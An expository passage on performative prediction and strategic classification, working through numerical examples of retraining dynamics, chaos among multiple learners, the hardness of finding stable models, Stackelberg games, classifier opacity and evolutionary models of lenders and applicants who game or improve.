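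Farina and Perdomo consider a forecaster who retrains on all past outcomes instead of the latest one. If the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43. The forecasts approach 0.5, but people's behaviour doesn't settle, and the outcome keeps switching between 0 and 1. The forecast matches the average outcome but doesn't help anyone predict the next one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can pass a very demanding set of calibration tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

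Strong convexity matters because a loss without curvature sends the best fit to an extreme. Suppose the model θ must lie between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, and the loss is β times the outcome times the model. The loss is then lowest at −1 if the last outcome was positive and at 1 if it was negative. A bank that starts at 0.001 therefore jumps to −1, then to 1, and keeps alternating, no matter how weakly people respond. If the bank adds a penalty with curvature γ, the best fit becomes −εβ/γ times the current model, as long as this stays within the limits. This is over-correction with b = εβ/γ, and it shrinks towards zero when b is below 1.

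A loss with a sharp corner can also make retraining cycle. Suppose the outcome is again εθ. The loss falls as the product of outcome and model falls, but only until the product reaches −1, and it includes a mild penalty on the model's distance from 1. The best fit is then the model nearest to 1 that brings the product to −1. With ε = 0.1, a model of 2 produces an outcome of 0.2, for which the best fit is −5. A model of −5 produces an outcome of −0.5, for which the best fit is 2, so retraining alternates between the two models.

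The last example uses a well-behaved loss, squared error, but the outcome responds too strongly to the model. The outcome is 1 + εθ, so retraining replaces θ by 1 + εθ. When ε is 1, the models are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable model exists because no number equals itself plus one. When ε is 1.5, a stable model exists at −2, but retraining from 0 moves away from it, to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on. Halfway steps only slow this growth, giving 0.5, 1.13, 1.91 and so on, because each retraining pushes the model further in the same direction rather than over-correcting.

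### What a tight condition means

Perdomo and colleagues call their convergence condition, ε < γ/β, tight because no weaker condition on these three numbers alone can guarantee convergence. For any β and γ, and any ε at or above γ/β, they can construct a loss function and a population with those values for which retraining fails to converge.

This leaves open what happens to a particular bank whose ε is too large, because ε measures the strongest response anywhere. For example, the best-fitting weight on balance might be 1 as long as the deployed weight is below 0.1, fall steeply to 0.6 as the deployed weight rises to 0.2, and stay at 0.6 after that. With squared error, the condition requires ε to be below 1, but the steep stretch makes it 4. Yet retraining from 0 gives 1, then 0.6, and stays there, because it never deploys a weight on the steep stretch. The direction of the response also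 matters, since a large shift in the data may hardly affect the best fit.

The credit-scoring simulation of Perdomo and colleagues shows the same gap. With the penalty they chose, γ was about 0.054 and β at least 2, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values they tried, only 0.01 was small enough. They also tested a version in which the bank takes one small step per round. None of their values met the theorem's stricter condition for this version, but the small ones converged anyway. Large values did make retraining diverge, and in a version with two features the models visibly oscillated. A bank that exceeds the theorem's limit therefore loses the guarantee, but its retraining may still converge.

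### Several learners and chaos

Most institutions share their users with competitors. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several learners that predict the same outcome and jointly influence it. Its example is a group of hedge funds that forecast a price and move it by trading on their forecasts. Each fund has an influence, which could represent its capital, and L is the total influence of all the funds.

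Their model is restrictive. Each learner predicts with a weighted sum of features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The outcome depends linearly on the same features, and each learner's weights reduce this dependence in proportion to its influence, so the more the funds rely on a signal, the less it predicts. The learners minimise squared error using *exponentiated gradient*. In each round, a learner multiplies every weight by a factor, which is larger if increasing that weight would reduce the error more, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The learning rate η controls how strongly the factors differ.

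If no feature is redundant, this system has exactly one stable point, which is also the optimum. Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions, learners with small enough learning rates converge to it. But they also prove that when there are two features that aren't too strongly correlated and all the learners share a fixed learning rate, the system becomes chaotic once L is large enough, whatever that rate is.

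Chaos here means *Li–Yorke chaos*. Such a system has an uncountably large set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. It also has cycles of every length. Each new learner adds influence, so even very slow learners become chaotic when there are enough of them, as does a single learner with enough influence. If new funds only divide the existing capital, L doesn't change and neither does the behaviour.

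The proof considers learners that all start with the same model, so that one number, the weight p on the first feature, describes them all. It changes by the rule

next p = p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(α(p − v))),

where v is the stable point and α is proportional to η(1 + L). In the simulation, v is 0.7 and α is 20η(1 + L). Piliouras and Yu found chaotic behaviour with η = 0.05 and L = 14, which makes α 15. Starting from 0.2, p then goes through 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985, 0.472, 0.965 and 0.340. A path that starts from 0.201 looks almost identical for several rounds, but after 17 rounds the first path is at 0.52 and the second at 0.36.

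Over-correction also causes this. Near the stable point of 0.7, each round multiplies p's distance from that point by 1 − 0.21α, so p can settle there only if α is below about 9.5. If each learner has an influence of 1 and the learning rate η is 0.05, p can settle with eight learners but overshoots further each round with nine. Halving η raises the limit to eighteen learners.

The swings average out, however. The first 17 values of p have a mean of 0.69, and the formula implies that the long-run mean is exactly 0.7 as long as p doesn't approach 0 or 1. An analyst who compared yearly averages would think the system had settled.

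For learners that retrain fully, the number of learners also matters. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier theorem by Narang and colleagues, which guarantees convergence if the squares of all the learners' εβ/γ values add up to less than 1. If each learner's value is 0.3, up to eleven learners meet this condition. Farina and Perdomo's own guarantee for random mixtures of past models holds for any number of learners, however strong their influence, but learners whose learning rates never shrink don't generally meet its condition.

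The chaos theorem has less bearing on practice than its name suggests, because the set of chaotic starting points can be vanishingly small, with almost every other starting point leading to an ordinary cycle. Piliouras and Yu also point out that their model leaves out the central element of strategic classification, that people change their features in response to the classifier.

### How hard it is to find a stable model

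Once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, no efficient procedure, whether retraining or another method, is likely to find a stable model in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the problem is then *PPAD-complete*, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Such problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding it, and most experts doubt that such a method exists. The margin above 1 depends on how accurate the answer must be. On their measure, finding a model that is stable to within 0.001 is already hard when εβ/γ is 1.07.

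This is true even for squared error and a linear response, as in this section's opening example but with many weights instead of one. If the weights could take any value, the firm could solve a set of linear equations. Limits on the weights make the problem hard, because the firm has to work out which weights end up at a limit.

Another of their results doesn't depend on any assumption about fast algorithms. If the response can be nonlinear, and a firm can learn about it only by deploying a model of its choice and seeing which model retraining would produce, then the number of trials needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If it doubled with each parameter, a model with 30 parameters would need about a billion trials. The proof builds a hard mathematical puzzle into the population's behaviour. Outcomes mostly repeat the current model's predictions, which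 keeps the sensitivity close to 1, but they also include a small part of the puzzle's value at that point. Each retraining therefore reveals only one more value of the puzzle.

A firm therefore can't count on eventually reaching a stable model by retraining, even with a better schedule. But real applicants have no reason to behave like a population constructed to be difficult. Anagnostides and colleagues show that efficient methods for finding a stable model exist at the threshold and very slightly above it, even though ordinary retraining can fail there. At b = 1, for example, the bank's alternating weights of 0 and 1 average 0.5, which is the stable weight.

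It is also unclear whether the hardness result extends to ordinary gaming. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a stable model is hard in a version of strategic classification where the institution also sets the penalties for gaming. They leave the standard version open and suspect that finding a stable model there may be easier. Finding a good classifier, however, is hard in general, even if "good" only means that changing any one person's label would not improve it.

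A firm that chooses at random among several models avoids the hardness result, but it still has to deploy those models to see how people respond. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day yet release only a few dozen models a year. Their method needs roughly d × log(1/a) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and a is the permitted error. Taken at face value, the formula gives about 46 deployments for ten parameters and an error of 0.01, or a year or two of releases. For a thousand parameters and an error of 0.001, it gives about 6,900, which would take more than a century. They also prove that when the permitted error is this small, no method can handle every possible response with far fewer deployments.

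### Could real systems behave like this?

Real scores have limits, so swings cannot keep growing. If the bank's weight on balance must stay between 0 and 1, over-correction with b = 1.5 eventually makes the weight alternate endlessly between 0 and 1. A runaway weight stops at the upper limit and stays there, so it counts as settled even if the model's predictions are badly wrong. Perdomo and colleagues show that limits also guarantee a stable model exists when the response is continuous and the loss is convex, but retraining may not reach it.

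Many systems also update in small steps, which greatly reduces over-correction. Hardt analyses a linear model that takes a small step after each noisy record. Under negative feedback of any strength, the model converges if the steps are small enough and shrink at a suitable rate. With a constant step size, it hovers near the stable point, at a distance that depends on the step size and the noise. Small steps help less when the response has a jump. In the threshold example, a forecaster who moves a tenth of the way each round ends up hovering around 0.5, but the outcome still flips between 0 and 1 as the forecast crosses 0.5.

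Cutoffs like the one in Wisconsin's schools are so common that Farina and Perdomo call the usual assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice". But the threshold example exaggerates the effect by giving everyone the same forecast, so everyone crosses the cutoff together. If the predictions for 1,000 pupils are spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising them all by 0.01 moves only about ten of them across the cutoff. Those ten lose their extra help, but the population as a whole changes gradually.

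In Piliouras and Yu's simulations, chaos persisted despite the noise introduced when learners estimated their errors from small samples. But noise makes chaos hard to recognise. A firm that releases a few dozen models a year produces a few dozen data points, and a chaotic series that short can easily pass for random variation. Over-correction is easier to detect, because each change in the model goes in the opposite direction to the one before. In the opening example with b = 1.5, the weight changes by 1, −1.5, 2.25 and −3.375, so an engineer could find b with Hardt's two-step method.

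## Theory: repeated games between a classifier and the people it judges

Retraining does not account for how applicants will respond to the next model. A bank that knew what applicants could change, and how much effort or money each change would take, could predict their response and choose its model accordingly. In game-theoretic models, whether this works better than retraining depends largely on which side adapts faster and on what applicants know about the model.

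### A classifier that commits in advance

Hardt and colleagues describe a game between an institution, called Jury, and the people it judges, called Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier and commits to it. Contestant then plays a *best response*, the action that serves a party best given the other's action. A refused person's best response is the least costly change that wins acceptance, if it costs less than the gain of 2. Jury wants its decisions to be right for people's original features. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the outcome when one party commits first, foreseeing the other's best response. Jury's classifier in this equilibrium is the performative optimum.

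Jury's best choice is easy to find if costs are *separable*. In the simplest case, every set of features has a price, and a change costs the difference between the new price and the old one. If an admissions office counts the books in a pupil's home, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Anyone who can afford some accepted set of features can also afford the cheapest accepted one, so Jury may as well accept everyone whose features have at least a certain price. To set this threshold, Jury uses data on people's original features to find the price that best separates the qualified from the unqualified, then adds 2, the most that anyone will spend on a change.

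This method is fast even when the true rule is too complicated for any fast algorithm to learn, because people's changes smooth out the fine detail that makes the rule hard. For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP.

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports that a spam classifier trained without accounting for gaming fell from 81% accuracy to about 54% once simulated spammers responded. Guessing would have scored 50%. To anticipate gaming, the designer must know how much money or effort it takes people to change the features the classifier measures, and must have data that nobody has manipulated. A bank may lack both if applicants have gamed its model for years.

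### A cut-off that retraining never reaches

Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Those with 5 or more will repay a loan, and the rest will default. Acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant and inflating a score costs 2 per point, so an applicant will add up to one point to be accepted, but never more than necessary. The bank sees only the inflated scores, but it eventually learns who would have repaid, including those it refused. It sets its cut-off in tenths of a point.

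The bank starts with a cut-off of 5. Applicants with true scores between 4 and 5, who make up 10% of all applicants, inflate their scores to exactly 5. The bank lends to all of them, and they all default. In the bank's data, nobody now has a score between 4 and 5, and these defaulters all appear at 5. A cut-off of 5.1 looks far better, because it would exclude all of them and wrongly refuse only the 1% of applicants between 5 and 5.1.

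When the bank deploys 5.1, however, the pile moves with the cut-off. Applicants with true scores between 4.1 and 5.1 now report 5.1. Of these, 9% of all applicants would default and 1% would repay. The same thing happens in each round:

| Cut-off | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions the data predict if the cut-off rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 10% | 1% |
| 5.1 | 9% | 2% |
| 5.2 | 8% | 3% |
| 5.3 | 7% | 4% |
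| 5.4 | 6% | 5% |
| 5.5 | 5% | 6% |

A bank that moves its cut-off only when doing so would strictly reduce errors on its data stops at 5.5. Lowering the cut-off doesn't help either, because nobody reports a score between 4.5 and 5.5. Any cut-off in that gap gives the same decisions on the bank's data, and a cut-off below it lets in more defaulters. At 5.5, 5% of the bank's decisions are wrong, and all of these errors are loans to people who will default.

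Another bank breaks ties by choosing the middle of the cut-offs that do equally well on its data, as some common classifiers do when they place the boundary halfway across a gap. It climbs to 5.5 in the same way, but at that point every cut-off in the gap from 4.5 to 5.5 is tied for best, so it goes back to 5.0. Its error rate returns to 10%, and it climbs again, repeating the cycle every six rounds. On average, it gets 7.5% of its decisions wrong.

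A cut-off of 6 would make no errors. Applicants with true scores between 5 and 6 would inflate them to 6 and get their loans, while nobody below 5 could reach it. Retraining from 5 never finds this cut-off, because at 5.5 the bank would wrongly predict from its data that a higher one would make more errors. If the bank deployed 5.6, the reliable applicants piled up at 5.5 would inflate their scores a little more to reach it, while the weakest defaulters could not, so errors would fall to 4%.

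If both banks started with a cut-off of 6, the first would stay there and the second would drop to 5.5, because nobody reports a score between 5 and 6 and every cut-off in that range appears to make no errors. The second bank would then drop to 5.0 and start cycling. To commit to 6, it would have to stop its software from retraining.

The cut-off of 6 also changes who inflates their scores. At any cut-off from 5 to 6, a tenth of applicants do so, by half a point on average, so the total effort is the same. At 5 these applicants are all future defaulters, while at 6 they are all reliable borrowers. A fifth of the applicants who deserve a loan must then inflate their scores to get one. The *social cost* of a model hardened against gaming is the effort that deserving users must make to be accepted.

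### Whoever updates more slowly leads

In the example above, applicants respond fully before the bank retrains. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues drop this assumption and let both sides adapt gradually. They argue that the order of moves depends on how often each side updates. If one side updates much more often, it can reach its best response between the slower side's moves. The slower side is then the leader and has to choose an action knowing that the other will react to it.

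Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best to write emails that get past it. But if the provider retrains it every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the clicks they get that week depend on the retrained filter, not the one they saw when writing. They then do best to choose emails that will shift the retrained filter in their favour. A real example comes from ride-sharing, where drivers sometimes log off together so that the pricing algorithm detects a shortage, then return when fares have risen.

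Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the two speeds lead to different equilibria. A slow institution can approach the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads. To do so, it has to try small variations of its model, wait for users to adapt to each one, and compare the results, because ordinary retraining won't reach that equilibrium. A fast institution retrains until its model fits the current data, and this process approaches the equilibrium in which users lead. An online platform that retrains continuously may therefore be letting users lead without intending to.

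Both sides can do better when users lead and the institution follows, as their example with linear regression shows. An outcome depends on one feature with a true weight of 1, and users can raise the feature by up to 2. The model has no constant term. If the institution leads, users add the full 2 whatever positive weight it chooses, so its best weight is only 0.2. Users gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 in predicted score, and the institution's loss, apart from unavoidable noise, is 0.40. If users lead, they add only 1 because they know that inflating the feature more will reduce its weight. The institution responds with a weight of 0.5, so users gain 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.25. If users can add at most 1, the order makes no difference.

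This example exaggerates the benefit because everyone inflates by the same amount, which a model with a constant term could subtract. The result for logistic regression, a standard classification method, is more convincing because only people with the unfavourable label inflate their features. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side is ever worse off when users lead. In their simulations, both sides were strictly better off if users could inflate by 2 and at most half the population had the favourable label. The advantage disappeared if users could inflate by only 1, or if 90% had the favourable label.

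However, the theorem treats all the people who game as a single player. A lone spammer who holds back barely changes the next filter, so he gains nothing unless other spammers hold back too. The users' payoff in the theorem also leaves out honest users, who may care a great deal about which equilibrium results.

### Learning from one applicant at a time

An institution may have to judge people as they arrive, without ever collecting data free of gaming. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with the *perceptron*, an algorithm that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and accepts anyone whose total is at least zero. If it wrongly refuses someone, it adds that person's features to the weights, and if it wrongly accepts someone, it subtracts them. When nobody games and some set of weights separates the qualified from the unqualified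 with room to spare, the perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes, however many people arrive.

Gaming breaks this guarantee. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a qualified applicant with features (0, −1) and an unqualified one with features (−0.5, −1). Anyone can shift their features by a distance of up to 0.5. After an earlier mistake on a third person, at (−1, 0), the classifier's weights are (1, 0).

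1. The qualified applicant has a total of 0, and the perceptron correctly accepts.
2. The unqualified applicant has a total of −0.5, raises the first feature by 0.5 and now looks identical to the qualified one. The perceptron accepts, which is a mistake, and subtracting (0, −1) changes the weights to (1, 1).
3. The qualified applicant returns with a total of −1. The nearest accepted point is 0.71 away, too far to reach, so the perceptron wrongly refuses. Adding (0, −1) changes the weights back to (1, 0).

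If applicants of these two types keep arriving in turn, the weights alternate forever and every decision after the first is wrong. Yet the weights (1, 0.5) would classify all three people correctly, because the qualified applicant could barely manage to be accepted and the other two could not.

Ahmadi and colleagues fix the algorithm with two changes. They raise the threshold by the greatest distance anyone will move, which is the same idea as the cut-off of 6. They also change how the algorithm learns from people it has wrongly accepted. People who game the classifier stop exactly at the threshold, so anyone there may have moved by some unknown distance. If such a person turns out to be unqualified, the algorithm moves their features back by the full possible distance before subtracting them from the weights. This may move the features too far back, but the correction still pushes the weights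 in the right direction.

When nobody games, the standard perceptron makes at most R²‖w\*‖² mistakes. R is the length of the longest true feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared features), and ‖w\*‖ grows as the gap between qualified and unqualified people narrows. With gaming, the modified perceptron makes at most (R + α)²‖w\*‖² mistakes, where α is the greatest distance anyone will move. For the three applicants above, the limits are 21 mistakes without gaming and 44 with it.

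Because the algorithm changes its weights only after a mistake, and the number of mistakes is limited, the weights eventually stop changing. The theorem doesn't specify when, and applicants may have to go on inflating their features even after the weights settle. The theorem also requires the true features to separate the two groups perfectly. Ahmadi and colleagues give examples in which their algorithm fails when the features don't.

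Two later papers extend the method. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) covers more ways of measuring the cost of a change. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) keeps the raised threshold but updates the weights only on people who, by its analysis, can't have manipulated their features.

### Hiding the classifier

In the models so far, applicants know the current rule. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study applicants who know only earlier rules, as when universities publish last year's cut-off scores. These applicants respond to an average of past classifiers that gives older ones less weight. Shao and colleagues assume that a perfect classifier exists, and find that hiding the current rule can multiply the number of mistakes an institution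 makes in the worst case, for two reasons.

Even after the institution deploys the right classifier, applicants keep using the tricks that suited earlier ones, and the new classifier makes mistakes until they adapt. If applicants give each classifier 0.9 times as much weight as the one that came after it, there can be about ten times as many mistakes as there would be if they responded only to the current one.

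Secrecy also deprives the institution of information. An applicant who can see that no change within their reach would win acceptance leaves their features alone, so if the refusal was a mistake, the institution learns the real features of a qualified person. An applicant who has to guess may change their features anyway. Suppose that three types of applicant can all imitate a fourth, and only one of the three is qualified. If the institution wrongly refuses a qualified applicant who has imitated the fourth type, it still doesn't know which of the three to accept. The number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of types that can imitate the same features.

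Shao and colleagues' algorithm keeps each classifier until it has made several mistakes, to give applicants time to learn it. With the factor of 0.9, it waits for twelve mistakes. But Shao and colleagues also show that if applicants use certain standard learning methods that sometimes pick a worse option, the institution may never stop making mistakes, even though a perfect classifier exists. These are worst-case results, in which an opponent chooses the order of applicants. Shao and colleagues also assume that applicants who can't see the rule still try to game it, so their result doesn't apply where secrecy stops people from trying.

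*Strategic Classification in the Dark* measures how much secrecy harms an institution that has already prepared for gaming. It defines the *price of opacity* as the error rate when applicants respond to their own estimate of the classifier, minus the error rate when they respond to the real one.

A small misunderstanding of the cut-off can have a large effect. Suppose the bank keeps its cut-off of 6 secret and applicants believe it is 5.8. Those with true scores between 5 and 5.8 inflate them to 5.8, and those between 5.8 and 6 do nothing because they think they are already safe. The bank refuses both groups, all of them reliable borrowers, and its error rate rises from zero to 10%. If applicants instead believe the cut-off is 6.2, most of them inflate more than they need to and get their loans. Only those between 5 and 5.2 give up, so the error rate is 2%. Cautious applicants would therefore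 aim too high, which costs them more but protects the bank.

The paper also simulated gaming on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Each simulated applicant estimated the classifier from a sample of other applicants' results. With small samples, secrecy added about 9 percentage points to the error rate, and the secret classifier refused roughly half of the qualified applicants whom an open one would have accepted. With samples of 4,096, secrecy still added about 4 points.

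In another simulation, applicants learned about the classifier only from their contacts in Prosper's social network. The classifier would have approved one applicant on her true features. But it had rejected almost all of her contacts, so she misjudged its criteria, changed her features and lost the loan. Keeping the classifier secret in this way favours people who know many successful applicants.

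The price of opacity can also be negative, because applicants' mistakes sometimes cancel out the classifier's. But a bank can't plan for this unless it knows what applicants believe. Even applicants with well-defined beliefs may be hard to predict. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that when a user only partly knows the classifier, computing a best response can take exponentially many steps, even with two features.

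### Committing to use data less

The cut-off of 6 works because everyone can inflate their score by the same amount. If some applicants could add two points, those with true scores between 4 and 5 would get past it. Raising the cut-off to 7 would stop them, but it would also shut out reliable applicants who can add only one point.

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, the economists Frankel and Kartik (2019) study people who differ in this way. One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites. The engine's data on a site is the sum of the site's true relevance and an amount of gaming, which equals the owner's skill at gaming times the weight the engine puts on the data. The engine's loss is the average squared difference between its ranking score and the site's true relevance.

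Suppose relevance and skill are unrelated and have equal variance. When the engine deploys a weight of b, the weight that best fits the resulting data is 1/(1 + b²). If the weight starts at 0, repeated retraining changes it to 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and it eventually settles at 0.68. The best weight to commit to is 0.59.

| Policy | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 |
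| Trust the data as if nobody gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Retrain until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.289 |

At a weight of 0.68, the engine makes the best possible use of its data. Lowering the weight slightly therefore adds almost no error at first, but it immediately reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. At 0.59, the error from uninformative data has fallen from 0.318 to 0.258, while putting too little weight on the data adds only 0.031.

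The commitment is hard to keep. When the engine uses a weight of 0.59, the data it collects fit a weight of 0.74, so an engineer who retrained on them would raise the weight and encourage gaming again. Frankel and Kartik add that a bank with many competitors may be unable to keep the commitment, since deliberately underusing credit data would put it at a disadvantage.

Commitment therefore leads to a stricter rule in the cut-off example and a gentler one here. The bank can cancel the inflation by raising the cut-off, because everyone inflates equally. In the search example, people differ in their skill at gaming, so the search engine can't tell a relevant site from a well-gamed one and has to reduce the reward for gaming.

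Most of the improvement in this example comes from retraining, and commitment removes only 9% of the remaining error. As long as relevance and skill are unrelated, the best weight is at least about 79% of the weight that retraining settles on. Commitment can matter much more when the least relevant sites are the best at gaming. But the advice can reverse if the institution values the skill itself. For example, a student who is good at preparing for tests may also do well in later courses, and a college might want to reward that.

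### When gaming gives way to improvement

An institution can also learn from retraining which features are worth rewarding. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, give the example of a university that can predict students' success from their school grades and the make of car their parents drive them to the visit day in. Only the grades affect success, while the car is a sign of other advantages.

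If the two features always go together in the records, a model that puts all its weight on grades fits exactly as well as one that splits the weight equally. Suppose the university deploys the model that splits the weight. Renting a better car is easier than raising grades, so many families rent one. A car that scores one point higher raises a student's predicted success by half a point but doesn't change their actual success. Once the records include these students, the two features no longer go together, and retraining moves all the weight to grades. Applicants can then raise their score only by improving their grades.

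Bechavod and colleagues prove that this works more generally in a linear model, if the institution retrains at intervals on all the data it has collected. Its estimate of a feature's effect becomes more accurate as more people change that feature. But it learns nothing reliable about features that nobody changes, so it can get stuck with a wrong model. In one of their examples, two features have true weights of 1 and 2, and the first model favours the weaker one. Everyone changes that feature, so the data contain no information about the other. If the model is fitted with the smallest weights that match the data, as is common, the second feature gets a weight of zero, and nobody ever has a reason to change it.

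The proposed remedy is to put a large weight on an untested feature whenever the data don't determine its weight. People then change each feature in turn, and the institution learns the true weights after about as many retrainings as there are features. Until then, it rewards people for features that may turn out to be irrelevant.

The result also depends on people making real changes. If students cheat in exams instead of studying, their grades rise without any effect on later success, and retraining can no longer identify grades as worth rewarding. Bechavod and colleagues also assume that changing one feature does not affect the others, which avoids most of the difficulty of working out cause and effect.

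Even if the institution knows which qualities matter, people may prefer to fake them because it is cheaper. If they face a single test, they choose whichever way of passing costs less. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, point out that repeated tests change this calculation, because some of what a person learns for one test remains for the next, while gaming leaves nothing behind. They show that the long-run cost of improving is

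(1 − patience × retention) × immediate cost of improving.

Patience is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now, and retention is the share of a skill that survives until then. Suppose each point takes 10 units of effort to gain by improving and 4 by gaming. With a patience of 0.9 and a retention of 0.8, the effective effort of improving falls to 2.8 units per point, which is less than gaming takes, so a well-designed system can make improving the better choice. If people retain only half of what they learn, the effective effort is 5.5 units, and they will never choose to improve, however the institution designs its tests.

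Huang and colleagues propose a ladder of tests with rising thresholds and rewards. A clear pass moves a person up a level, a clear failure moves them down, and anything in between leaves them where they are. Higher levels also offer better opportunities to learn, which increase a person's skill. If a threshold is too low, people reach it at least partly by gaming and rely on this learning to make up for what they forget. If it is too high, they either reach it entirely by gaming or give up. Between these extremes, people who are already close enough to the threshold reach it honestly. Under fairly mild conditions, a suitable sequence of thresholds can let a person reach any level without gaming.

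A companion paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), considers tests with uncertain results and people who think only one step ahead. When thresholds rise gradually, people who never game can do better in the long run than people who never improve. Under other sequences of thresholds, gaming works better, and completely unqualified people can reach very high levels.

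In both papers, the institution sets its thresholds in advance and never retrains. This matters because a person invests in a skill partly for the rewards it will bring in later rounds. If the institution might change what it rewards when it next retrains, that investment is worth less, and gaming becomes more attractive.

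## Theory: whole populations of users and institutions

Real applicants rarely work out a best response. Many copy what worked for a friend, and lenders copy profitable competitors. Evolutionary game theory, first developed to model natural selection among animals, describes this kind of adaptation by tracking the share of each population that uses each strategy.

### Strategies that spread when they pay

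The usual rule for how these shares change is the *replicator equation*:

rate of change of a strategy's share = share × (strategy's payoff − average payoff in the population).

A strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the population average and less common when it earns less. Suppose half of all lenders are strict and earn 2.5 per applicant, while the other half are moderate and lose 5. The average is −1.25, so strict lending spreads. As it does, the average rises towards 2.5 and the growth slows.

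Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, apply this rule to three populations. Lenders are either moderate or strict. "Good" users would repay a loan anyway, and can leave their application as it is or adapt (improve it further). "Bad" users would default unless they improve, and can improve or fake. A lender earns ρ = 10 from a repaid loan, loses λ = 50 on a default, and earns nothing from a refusal. A loan is worth 50 to the user. Adapting or improving costs the user 5, and faking costs 1.

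In the first scenario, moderate lenders can't detect faking. Each cell below gives the lender's payoff, then the user's.

| Lender | Good user, unchanged | Good user adapts | Bad user fakes | Bad user improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10, 50 | 10, 45 | −50, 49 | 10, 45 |
| Strict | 0, 0 | 10, 45 | 0, −1 | 0, −5 |

The strict lender's threshold is so high that only good users who adapt can reach it. This keeps out fakers, but also good users who change nothing and bad users who have really improved.

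If each population starts evenly split, faking spreads among bad users, because each lender treats fakers and improvers alike and faking is cheaper. Moderate lenders lose money on the fakers, so strict lending spreads too. Adapting costs good users 5 and protects a loan worth 50, so they gain by adapting once more than a tenth of lenders are strict. In the end all lenders are strict, all good users adapt and all bad users fake.

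At this point the lenders' records would look perfect, because the lenders accept every good user and refuse every bad one. But every good user pays 5 for a loan they already deserved, and no bad user has a reason to improve. When half of users are good, every starting point that Couto and colleagues tried leads to this outcome.

A lenient outcome is also stable if enough users are good. In this outcome, lenders are moderate, good users change nothing and bad users fake. A strict lender here would refuse everyone and earn nothing. A moderate lender gains 10 from each good user and loses 50 on each bad one, so it does better if the share of good users exceeds λ/(λ + ρ) = 50/60, or about 0.83. When 85% of users are good, it earns 8.5 − 7.5 = 1 per applicant.

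Even then, only 15% of starting points lead to the lenient outcome, rising to 30% if a repaid loan earns 20 instead of 10. The strict outcome remains stable because once good users have adapted, a strict lender accepts all of them and still avoids the fakers.

In the second scenario, moderate lenders can detect all faking, so strict lenders have no advantage. Bad users do better by improving as long as more than 8% of lenders are moderate. From 96% of starting points, the populations reach the best outcome for everyone, in which lenders are moderate, good users change nothing and bad users improve. In the remaining cases, the populations can get stuck if all good users have adapted and all bad users are faking before moderate lending spreads. Both kinds of lender then accept the same people, so they earn the same.

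### Telling refused applicants how to qualify

Perfect detection is hard for a lender to achieve. In their third scenario, Couto and colleagues return to moderate lenders who can't detect faking, but let strict lenders offer *algorithmic recourse*, which is advice to refused applicants on what to change in order to qualify. Strict lenders now accept bad users who follow the advice and improve, and still catch those who fake.

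From an even start, all bad users end up improving, whereas none did without the advice. But about 65% of lenders end up strict, and all good users still bear the burden of adapting. At that point both kinds of lender accept everyone and earn the same, so the mix of lenders stops changing.

Other starting points lead to a lasting cycle. One example begins with 85% of lenders moderate, half of good users adapting and only 10% of bad users faking. Good users soon stop adapting, and then lenders and bad users chase each other:

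1. When nearly all lenders are moderate, faking is cheaper than improving and almost as likely to succeed, so it spreads.
2. Moderate lenders lose money on the fakers, and strict lending spreads.
3. Fakers meet more strict lenders, who refuse them, so more bad users improve.
4. With few fakers left, strict lenders mainly lose business by refusing good users who haven't adapted. Moderate lending spreads again.

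The payoffs determine the turning points. An 8% risk of losing the loan cancels out the 4 that a bad user saves by faking, so faking spreads when fewer than 8% of lenders are strict. A strict lender avoids a loss of 50 on each faker but gives up 10 on each good user, so with equal numbers of good and bad users, strict lending spreads when more than 20% of bad users fake. The populations circle around these two values. Strict lenders average 8% of the market, below the 10% at which adapting is worthwhile, so good users never start adapting again.

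Under these formulas, the average share of fakers would stay at 20% even if faking cost 3 instead of 1, because that share depends only on the lenders' payoffs and the mix of users. The average share of strict lenders would instead fall from 8% to 4%.

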